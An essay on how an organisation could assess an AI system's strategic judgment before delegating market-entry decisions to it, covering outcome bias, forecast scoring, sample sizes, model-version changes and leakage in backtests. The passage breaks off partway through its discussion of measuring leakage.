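# Establishing a trustworthy track record for AI strategic judgment

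## What a track record must show, and why strategy makes it hard

An organisation that lets an AI system make important decisions needs reason to believe that the system decides well. For many tasks this is easy to get, as when a firm runs a translation system on a thousand documents and has people check the results. Strategic decisions are much harder to check. Suppose a retailer is considering whether an AI system, instead of its managers, should make its market-entry decisions. The retailer makes four of these a year, deciding for each candidate country whether to open stores, when and on what scale. Each entry ties up money for years.

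Market entry calls for strategic judgment, which means choosing under uncertainty among actions that are hard to reverse and whose results take months or years to appear. Delegation means letting the AI's choice take effect without a human deciding the case again. If the managers read the AI's memo and then make up their own minds, they have only taken advice. The natural basis for delegating is a track record, meaning judgments that were dated and fixed before anyone knew their outcomes, together with those outcomes. The dates matter because almost anyone can explain a failure after it happens. The retailer hopes the record will reveal the AI's decision quality, which is how good its choices were given what it could know at the time, as distinct from how they turned out.

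*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the editors' 2026 introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, asks how anyone could measure success in strategy. It predicts that organisations will give AI systems discretion where performance is easiest to measure, whether or not the systems reason as a human strategist would. It cites the precedent of algorithmic trading, where a verified measure showed that machines performed better and competition then led firms to hand decisions to them fairly quickly. The essay also ranks the roles an AI system could fill, from an analyst who summarises information up to a chief executive. The top rank includes market entry, mergers and changes of business model, so the retailer is asking about the hardest case.

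### Good decisions and good results

Letting the system choose a market and seeing what happens is an obvious but unreliable test, because a decision can be good and its result bad, or the reverse, as in two of the four cells below.

| | Stores prosper | Stores fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The retailer studied demand, rents and rivals, and the market developed much as expected | The retailer did the same careful study, and a currency crisis that nobody had reason to expect wiped out the margins |
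| **Bad decision** | The retailer entered on a hunch, and its main rival happened to withdraw | The retailer entered on a hunch, and the customers never came |

Someone who sees only that the stores prospered can tell which column of the table the case belongs in, but still has to guess the row. One success is weak evidence of skill. Suppose the retailer thinks the system is equally likely to be skilled, with 60% of its entries succeeding, or unskilled, with 50% succeeding. After one success, the probability that it is skilled should rise from 50% to about 55% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5)).

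People give too much weight to results when they judge decisions, even when the results should count for nothing. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions, knowing both how things had turned out and everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven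 still showed the bias.

The fifth experiment comes closest to the retailer's problem, because it measured willingness to delegate. The 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other, the "mystery deck", held an unknown mix. In one version the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card is a sign that the mystery deck may be short of red. So the classmate who lost had reasoned better than the classmate who won. Yet the students' willingness to delegate tended to follow the luck of the draw rather than the quality of the reasoning. Of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide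 for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

These studies used small samples of students and hypothetical cases, but the basic effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a much larger gap than in 1988. The gap may be larger partly because participants had no earlier rating to remember and repeat, and partly because the study used a single scenario. Most participants thought that outcomes *should* count when judging a decision. Only 44 disagreed, and as a group they were biased too.

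Results can still be informative. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that outcomes over a run of similar decisions can teach something about the odds. A track record is an attempt to get such a run. The alternative is to examine the decision itself. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separates two questions that people often merge: whether a system's choices agree with some benchmark of labels or outcomes, and whether the system combines probabilities and preferences in line with a stated standard of choice. The retailer could already test the second, for instance by raising the estimated rents in a proposal and checking that the system favors entry less. Passing would show that the system is consistent, but it may still be consistently wrong about rents.

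### Why market entry yields so little feedback

A lender's software may decide thousands of loans in a week, but the retailer makes only four market-entry decisions a year. After five years it has made twenty, far too few to tell a modest edge from luck. The decisions also differ so much that a good call on Poland is weak evidence about Vietnam, where the customers, landlords and laws are different.

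The results also come late. New stores often lose money for a year or two, as planned, so the retailer can learn almost nothing from an early loss. Helzner describes the same difficulty in insurance, where staff must sort a claim today but the information needed to judge that choice emerges over months or years. An AI's track record also belongs to one version of the system, meaning a fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and data access. By the time the retailer knows how this year's entries went, it will probably be using a different version and will have to argue that the old record still applies.

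Suppose the Polish stores do well after all. The AI chose Poland, but a manager picked the sites, the exchange rate moved, a competitor ran into debt, and head office sent its best people. Any of these could account for the profit. *Can AI Do Strategy?* counts this problem of attributing causes among the main differences between strategy and trading, and adds that strategy's objective is less well defined. If the Polish stores lose money but keep a rival out of the region, it is unclear whether to record the decision as a success.

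The record also lacks results for markets the retailer did not enter. The AI advised against Vietnam and the retailer stayed out, so there are no Vietnamese stores to test that advice against. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened had the retailer chosen another option, and for most strategic decisions nobody ever observes it. These missing outcomes make a record favor overly cautious systems, because a system that approves only the safest markets will have a high success rate, and the profits it passed up will not appear in the record.

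Occasionally the retailer does learn something about how the option it rejected might have turned out, say because a rival opens in Hanoi and thrives. That information also needs careful handling, because it can bias how people judge the decision. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey told students about a man who chose between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and they revealed how the gamble would have come out even when he declined it. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated taking the sure money 15.1 on average when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, although his choice and everything he could have known were the same in both cases.

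### Kind and wicked learning environments

Psychologists have a name for settings like the retailer's. In *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015), Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer distinguish the setting where a person acquires information from the setting where they apply it. In a kind environment the two match closely, which the researchers consider necessary for accurate inference. In a wicked environment they do not match, and experience can mislead. Hogarth's standard example of someone in a kind environment, quoted in the blog post *Is teaching a wicked game*, is a meteorologist, who gets prompt and accurate feedback on her forecasts. His example for a wicked environment is an emergency room physician.

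Hogarth and colleagues open their paper with a worse case. In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. The retailer could produce a similarly misleading track record without noticing. If the AI gives the Portuguese stores a low chance of success and head office therefore gives them a small budget and a junior manager, the stores may well fail, and the forecast will count as accurate.

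Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had spent his career studying experts who use it well, reached a related conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Market entry meets neither condition well. Its regularities shift as competitors react, and nobody gets much practice from four decisions a year.

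That verdict applies to the retailer's managers as much as to any machine. An AI system can read about far more market entries than a manager will ever take part in, but this only partly solves the problem of practice, because writing about business strategy is itself a wicked learning environment. People write much of it after the results are in, about firms that became famous for succeeding or failing, and they are presumably as prone to outcome bias as Baron and Hershey's students were.

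### Scoring forecasts

People disagree over whether these difficulties can be overcome. Optimists argue that AI systems have improved at parts of programming that are also hard to verify, and that an AI strategist could be checked through forecasts across many fields, searches for contradictions in its advice, and deliberate attacks by other AI systems. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have proposed testing AI systems on the kind of work that would be delegated to them. Sceptics accept that an AI might one day be better than people at judging, for example, which listed companies should dismiss their chief executives, but they doubt that anyone could know this with enough confidence to act on it.

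The optimists also point out that human strategists have passed no such tests, and that most prominent ones would refuse to take them. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the managers' judgment as a gold standard, but it does not help the retailer much, because the managers' lack of a track record does not give the AI one. The sceptics are more convincing than the optimists about whole strategic decisions. Their case is weaker for the forecasts within those decisions, because forecasts can be scored.

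Scoring starts with calibration, which is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated system gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts near 70%. Calibration is also not enough by itself. Suppose half of the retailer's entries into new countries succeed. A system that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the retailer choose between countries.

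The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures more than calibration. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The system that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A second system might sort the same countries into good prospects and poor ones, giving the good ones 80% and the poor ones 20%. If those figures are right, its average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Both systems are calibrated, but the second scores better because it can tell the countries apart.

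The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A system that estimates 80% but reports 100% to look decisive worsens its own expected score from 0.16 to 0.20.

The retailer can use this by breaking a market entry into many questions that resolve sooner, such as whether the first five Polish stores will reach their sales target within a year, whether the main competitor will cut prices by the summer, and whether the permits will arrive on time. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* offers some encouragement, reporting that people's probability judgments improve when someone arranges for them to learn in a kind environment. But a choice of market also depends on what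 the retailer wants and on which options anyone thought to consider. A system could forecast Polish store sales very accurately and never suggest selling to Poland online.

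## How many decisions it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose the retailer sets a profit target before each market entry and counts the entry as a success if the stores reach it. By that measure, half of the managers' entries have succeeded, and the AI's vendor claims its system would succeed in 60%. Even if the claim is true, the retailer will need about 153 decisions to confirm it, which would take 38 years at four decisions a year.

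### Where the 153 comes from

The retailer has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. By the usual convention, a system with no edge should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, and a system with a true success rate of 60% should have an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power.

A system with no edge averages 0.5*n* successes in *n* decisions, with a standard deviation of 0.5√*n*. Luck lifts only about 5% of such systems more than 1.645 standard deviations above that average, so the retailer puts the pass mark there. A 60% system averages 0.6*n* successes, with a standard deviation of about 0.49√*n*. For 80% of such systems to pass, their average has to lie 0.842 of their own standard deviations above the pass mark. The distance between the two averages, 0.1*n*, must cover both margins:

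0.1*n* = 1.645 × 0.5√*n* + 0.842 × 0.49√*n* ≈ 1.235√*n*

So √*n* is about 12.35, and *n* is about 153. The same calculation for other success rates shows how quickly the required number of decisions grows as the edge shrinks.

| True success rate | Decisions needed | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 154 |
| 60% | 153 | 38 |
| 65% | 67 | 17 |
| 70% | 37 | 9 |

Stopping early doesn't help much. After five years and 20 decisions, the system would need 15 successes to pass at the 5% level. A system that truly succeeds 60% of the time would get that many only about one time in eight, so the retailer would learn almost nothing from a failed test.

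These figures are also optimistic because they treat the outcomes as independent. Four entries in the same year are affected by the same world economy and the same head office, so they tend to do well or badly together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, four entries provide about as much information as two independent ones (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 2.1), and the 38 years become about 73. Engineers who assess software face the same problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can account for doubt about independence when a system has passed all its tests so far.

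### Comparing the AI with the managers

The retailer can use fewer decisions if the AI and the managers judge the same proposals. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements help show which is better.

Say they disagree on 20% of proposals, and the AI is right in 65% of those cases. If the two were equally good, the AI would be right in half, so the retailer has to tell 65% from 50%. By the table, that takes about 67 disagreements, which would require about 335 proposals (67 / 0.2), or 84 years of market entries.

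This still takes fewer decisions than comparing two separate sets would. An AI that wins 65% of the disagreements is right 6 percentage points more often overall (0.2 × (0.65 − 0.35)). The retailer would need about 840 decisions from each side to detect a gap of that size, such as 60% against 54%, between two separate sets.

A retailer that looks at 40 candidate countries a year could collect 335 joint judgments in a little over eight years. But it would learn how its stores performed only in the few countries it entered. Randomly assigning some of the contested decisions can partly fill that gap.

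### How far a short record should move opinion

The executives can't wait 38 years, and they may care less about passing a test than about how much to believe after the ten decisions they have. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule. A success is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 times as likely under the 60% hypothesis as under the 50% hypothesis, and a failure is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. Each success therefore multiplies the odds of skill by 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.8. Eight successes and two failures multiply the odds by 1.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 2.75.

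If the executives began by giving the vendor's claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, the new odds are about 0.69 to 1, or 41%. They should still think it more likely than not that the system has no edge. If they had started at 50%, they would now be at 73%. After ten decisions, their conclusion still depends heavily on their starting estimate, which the vendor has an incentive to push up.

Eight out of ten is also a better record than a skilled system usually has. A system that succeeds 60% of the time will typically have 12 successes after 20 decisions. That record favors skill over luck by only 1.5 to 1, which raises a 20% starting belief that the system is skilled to 27%.

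### Disasters that have not happened yet

Some market entries go so badly that they endanger the whole company. Twelve AI decisions without such a disaster should not reassure the retailer. If each decision carries a chance *f* of disaster, the chance of 12 clean decisions is (1 − *f*)¹². At 95% confidence, the retailer can rule out only values of *f* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *f*)¹² = 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 22%, so three clean years are consistent with a system that causes a disaster in about one entry in five. The retailer would need 59 clean decisions to bring the upper bound on *f* below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

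The makers of self-driving cars had this problem on a much larger scale. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the formula above, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

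Showing that the cars were *better* than people would take far longer. If their true fatality rate was 20% lower, a test with 95% confidence and 80% power would require more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If it was 5% lower, the test would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the human benchmark changes, since American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The retailer's managers may improve too, perhaps by using AI advice.

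More common failures are easier to study. The cars would need only 1.6 million failure-free miles to show that they match the human rate of reported crashes, as opposed to deaths. The retailer could track missed sales targets and early store closures. But it would then have to assume that a system with few small failures also has few ruinous ones, which is far from obvious. A system could forecast sales very well and still miss the risk that a government will seize foreign-owned shops.

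One criticism of the RAND calculation is that it leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, a researcher whose group had reworked the problem argued that nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without many precautions, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. That seems right, and it applies to the retailer, which may have reasons besides the AI's track record to trust it. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

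### Picking the best of twenty

So far the retailer has tested one system. In practice it might try twenty, differing in model, instructions or data, and keep the one with the best record. A system with no skill has a 5.5% chance (56 / 1,024) of getting eight or more decisions right out of ten. Even if none of the twenty had any skill, the chance that at least one would get eight or more right is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%, assuming their results are independent.

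To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%, it would have to raise the pass mark to ten out of ten, which a system that is truly right 60% of the time would reach only 0.6% of the time. Retesting the winner on new decisions is better, because an unskilled system would again have a 5.5% chance of passing.

AI systems built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them have fewer independent chances of succeeding by luck than twenty coin-flippers. But the retailer may not see every system that was tried. A vendor can test 200 versions and present the best one as if it were the only one, and the retailer couldn't detect this from the winning record alone.

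### What finance has learned about track records

Investors have dealt with short and flattering records for decades. Their usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how long a record must be before an investor can be confident that the true ratio exceeds some benchmark. They call this the minimum track record length. At 95% confidence, the number of periods needed is

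*n* = 1 + [1 − *γ*₃*S* + (*γ*₄ − 1)*S*² / 4] × [1.645 / (*S* − *S*\*)]²

where *S* is the observed ratio per period and *S*\* is the benchmark. The term *γ*₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. The term *γ*₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common.

In an example from *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017), an investor who sees an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 needs 3.24 years of monthly returns to be confident that the true ratio is above 1, if those returns follow a bell curve. If the returns instead have a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, the investor needs 4.99 years, because a fund that earns small, steady gains and occasionally loses a great deal can look excellent for years.

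Measuring more often helps little. With daily instead of monthly bell-curve returns, the required record shortens only from 3.24 years to 2.73, although the investor has about twenty times as many numbers. The same caution applies if someone proposes to lengthen the record of the retailer's AI by counting weekly sales in each new store, because a thousand weeks of Polish sales still come from one decision to enter Poland.

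The same presentation applies the formula to indexes of hedge funds. Funds that specialised in betting against shares had a ratio so low that they would have needed 122 years to show it was above zero. Funds that balanced their bets for and against shares would have needed less than two years.

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) offers a separate correction for selection, based on the number of strategies tried and the shape of the returns. In effect, it raises the benchmark from zero to the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce among that many attempts. The retailer can do the same with its twenty systems. A single system with no skill averages five successes out of ten, but the best of twenty such systems averages about 7.9, so a top score of eight is unremarkable.

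The correction works only if someone counted the attempts. LeCompte, summarising related research on the investment site CXO Advisory, reports that trying 45 or more configurations of a strategy on five years of data "almost guarantees" a Sharpe ratio of 1 without any true skill. That is a bit strong, since the best of 45 would reach about 1 only on average, but an investor who sees only the best result still can't tell whether it came from skill or luck. The retailer should log every version it tries, including those it quickly abandons.

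### Why a spectacular success can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that one brilliant call may be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. If an AI alone foresaw a boom in some neglected country, an executive who counted that call for more than ten ordinary ones might therefore be rewarding poor judgment.

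Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts them, while one who overreacts to a single signal predicts them often and is occasionally right. For example, suppose a careful system and a wild one each judge 100 countries, five of which will boom. The careful system predicts two booms and gets one right, while the wild one predicts 30 and gets three right. If a retailer hears only that one of the systems correctly predicted a boom, and initially thought each equally likely to be the source, the odds are now 3 to 1 that the prediction came from the wild system.

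The survey data fit this explanation. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct predictions of unusual events (six) had the worst overall accuracy. That analyst's forecasts of interest rates and inflation missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues did not. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

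Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions give no information about competence, a stronger claim than the retailer needs. A forecaster with good private information would also make unusual predictions, and would be right more often than by chance. The retailer can distinguish that forecaster from one who guesses wildly by checking their failed predictions, which a full dated record includes and an anecdote in a sales presentation leaves out.

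Denrell also contrasts start-ups, where luck explains much of the variation, with retail, where he thinks a firm has to be very good to succeed. But when the retailer opens in a country where nobody knows its name, it is more like a start-up than an established chain, so the outcome may still depend heavily on luck.

### When a few decisions carry most of the value

Misses are not always a sign of bad judgment, though. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of making $100 million on each entry and otherwise loses $3 million. Its expected profit is $2.15 million per entry, but after five years and 20 entries, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that its record consists entirely of losses.

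With the signs reversed, a system makes $3 million on 19 entries out of 20 and loses $100 million on the other. It loses an average of $43 million over every 20 entries, yet it has the same 36% chance of showing 20 successes out of 20. Ranking these two systems by success rate would favor the wrong one.

The retailer should therefore record how much money each decision gained or lost, as well as whether it succeeded. This does not remove the statistical problem, because when one decision in 20 determines whether a system is worth having, the useful sample is closer to the number of such decisions than to the total. A record of 20 decisions may contain none of them. The retailer can depend less on these rare decisions by capping how much the AI may commit to any one country, but a cap also gives up some of the profit from the rare winner.

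### When the record expires

Even a retailer willing to wait 38 years could not test the same version for that long, because developers replace their models within months. A version used for a year makes four market-entry decisions. A system with no skill gets all four right 1 time in 16 (6.25%), so even a perfect record over that year cannot pass a 5% test.

When a new version of a model replaces an old one, an assessor could add the old version's record to the new one's. This may seem cautious, because newer models are usually better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues examined this reasoning for safety-critical software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). They asked what an assessor may conclude about a new system from the old one's record and a stated level of confidence that the new one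 is no worse.

Their results show how much the value of an old system's record depends on confidence that its replacement is no worse. Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is 90% confident that the replacement is no worse. Without any tests of the replacement, its expected failure rate could be as high as about 10%, because the assessor's beliefs allow a 10% chance that it fails every time. This is a deliberate worst case, and few people would expect a new model to fail every time.

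A few tests of the new system help a great deal. In a slightly different example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate is then 11% before testing and about 0.5% after ten uses without a failure. Further successes cannot bring it below one in 1,000, the limit the assessor claimed for the old system.

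Littlewood and colleagues also found that starting from the old system's record and updating it with the new system's results gives an optimistic estimate, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. The improvement may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one. A terrible system would soon fail a test, but a mediocre one can pass many, so its successes are weaker evidence than they appear.

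Relying on the old system's record can require more testing than ignoring it. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who was 90% confident that the new system was no worse than the old one needed 100,000 failure-free runs to support a claim that would have taken about 40,000 under a standard calculation that ignores the old system's record. With complete confidence that the new system was no worse, 100,000 runs supported a claim that would otherwise have taken 175,000.

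How much of an old record the retailer may keep should therefore depend on what changed. If engineers fix a fault in how the system reads rental data, or add a check that blocks proposals above a spending limit, most of the earlier evidence probably still applies. But if they replace the underlying model, the new one may weigh the same facts differently. The retailer can test this by giving both versions the same new proposals. If they nearly always reach the same verdict for similar reasons, the old results are useful evidence about the new version. If they often disagree, the new version is effectively a new decision-maker with a short record.

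The retailer can also give the old decisions partial weight, instead of counting them fully or ignoring them. At half weight, the earlier record of eight successes out of ten favors skill by about 1.66 to 1 instead of 2.75 to 1, and raises a 20% starting belief in skill to 29% instead of 41%. The choice of one half is a judgment, and the retailer should make it before seeing which weight would make the new version look best.

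An unchanged version's record can also stop predicting its performance if the retailer uses it somewhere new. Littlewood and colleagues note that their mathematics applies equally to an old system in a new environment, and give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused a guidance component that had worked on Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. Similarly, a system's record of choosing well among European countries may not predict how well it will judge Vietnam when the retailer first asks about it.

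## Backtests on past events and decisions

A tester can score more than four decisions a year by using past ones. In a backtest, an AI system judges past cases as if their outcomes were still unknown. The tester picks a date, say 1 March 2023, gives the system only information that existed then, asks for a judgment, and scores it against what happened next. The retailer could ask whether a Polish rival would open 50 stores by the end of 2023 and calculate the Brier score immediately.

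*The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends repeating a backtest over successive periods and giving the system only documents that were available when each decision was due. It also recommends leaving a gap between periods so that commentary written after an event doesn't get into the test.

The main attraction of backtests is speed. The retailer would need decades of market entries to confirm a modest edge, but a system can work through hundreds of past cases in a day. The tester can also clear the system's memory between runs, so it can judge the proposal for the Polish stores fifty times, each time with a different rent, and the tester can see where its advice changes. A manager who knows that the stores failed can't judge the proposal afresh. When a new version comes out, the tester can run it on the same cases that afternoon, which partly solves the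 problem of records that expire.

But clearing the memory removes only what the system picked up during the test, and the model may already have learned the answer in training.

### How the answer gets in

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the chosen date reaches the system and inflates its score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) documents it in several published benchmarks and in the search engines that AI forecasters use.

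Testers can guard against leaks from training by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the stated end of its training data. But developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that nothing later got in. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer boundary, but it leaves testers with only the events since then, so backtesting loses much of its speed.

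Search tools also leak later information. A system that can't look anything up forecasts poorly, so testers usually let it search the web with a filter that excludes pages published after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One of those pages had the wrong date. Another was an old article about the Electoral College, which today's search engine ranked highly because of what happened later. Even an accurate date filter would include that article, because it was published before the cutoff.

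*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. Information from after the cutoff got through in updated articles, boxes of related stories and pages with unreliable dates, and it substantially inflated the forecasting scores. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested three search tools made for AI systems and found them no safer. Tavily attached no dates to its results, so nobody could check its filter. Exa let through the 61% of its results that had no date, and 12% of Serper's results were from after the cutoff. A Gemini model using Exa's filtered results had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model, or even the prediction market, achieved on evidence collected live.

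A second filter helps. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a backtest in which an AI auditor found leaks in only 137 (1.37%) of 10,000 search results that had passed the benchmark's filter. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 results the auditor had cleared. Even a rate this low can affect many questions, because a forecaster may read dozens of results for each one. If it reads 50, and each has an independent 1.37% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9863⁵⁰, or about 50%. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would reduce the share of questions affected. Searching a stored copy of the web from the date in question is more robust, if someone made one.

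Which questions a backtest includes can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. You can infer that the answer is yes, because the visitor couldn't yet rule it out. Likewise, suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system can infer that the answer is no from the current date and the fact that the question already has an answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason.

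The problem is worse when testers write the questions afterwards from news reports, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. On one set of yes-or-no questions written this way, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Testers can avoid the first flaw by using only questions for which they could have verified *every* possible answer by the time of the test, but the second is harder to fix after the fact.

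Even a backtest without leaks contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Suppose a system forecasts American politics in 2025 using only information available in September 2024. If it assumes that one candidate will win the election, it will do either very well or very badly on dozens of questions at once. When many systems are tested this way, the one with the best score will probably be one that made a lucky bet. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date. The retailer would need the same precaution, since its entries in any one year also tend to do well or badly together.

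### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff proves nothing

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that testers can't reliably detect leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. A much higher score on the earlier events doesn't prove that the model memorised the answers, and equal scores don't prove that the backtest is clean, though testers often draw both conclusions.

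Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in its training data. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects new forecasting questions and scores forecasts as events unfold. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's accuracy with the crowd's in each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. An auditor applying the usual standard would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised answers.

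The likely explanation is that a model trained on text up to December has more relevant information about a January election than about one the following autumn. Zhang and Stadie call this recency, and it is legitimate knowledge. A backtest score combines recency, skill and leakage, and both recency and leakage change with distance from the cutoff.

The tester also can't separate a model's skill from the effect of leaks by asking more questions. Suppose a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.10. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with any score without leaks from 0.10 to 1, the worst possible, so the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leaks either. A model that would score 0.20 before the cutoff and 0.15 after it without leaks will score 0.15 on both sides if leaks improve the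 earlier score by 0.05.

### How much a partial leak is worth

A model can benefit from leaked information without having memorised the outcome. For example, a model asked to forecast a company's bankruptcy as of a given date may have read that the company's suppliers were complaining some weeks after that date. Zhang and Stadie model this by assuming that a leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the leak-free probability to the outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − *w*) times the leak-free error. Since the Brier score squares the error, the leak removes a share 1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*) of the leak-free score.

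Suppose a model without leaked information would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, which full memorisation of the outcome would reduce to 0. If the model absorbs half the leaked signal (*w* = 0.5), its forecast rises to 0.7 and its score falls to (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is 75% of the reduction from full memorisation. If it absorbs 30% of the signal (*w* = 0.3), its forecast rises to 0.58 and its score falls to about 0.18, which is 51% of that reduction.

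The formula also implies that leaks inflate scores most on outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered well. If the forecast without the leak was 0.9 and the event happened, even perfect knowledge of the outcome could improve the score by only 0.01. If that forecast was 0.1, absorbing half the signal improves the score by about 0.61. The strategic calls that would most impress an executive, such as foreseeing a boom that everyone else missed, are therefore the ones a leak inflates most.

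### Two ways to measure the leak

Backtests are still usable if the tester brings in something from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie offer two options.

One way to measure leakage is to check whether a model's performance suddenly drops for events just after its known training cutoff. Its forecasting skill should change gradually from one week to the next, but it can't have memorised outcomes from after the cutoff, so the size of a sudden drop measures the leakage there. The drop doesn't show how much leakage affected events two years earlier, and it may be too small if the training data contains little about the last few weeks before the cutoff.

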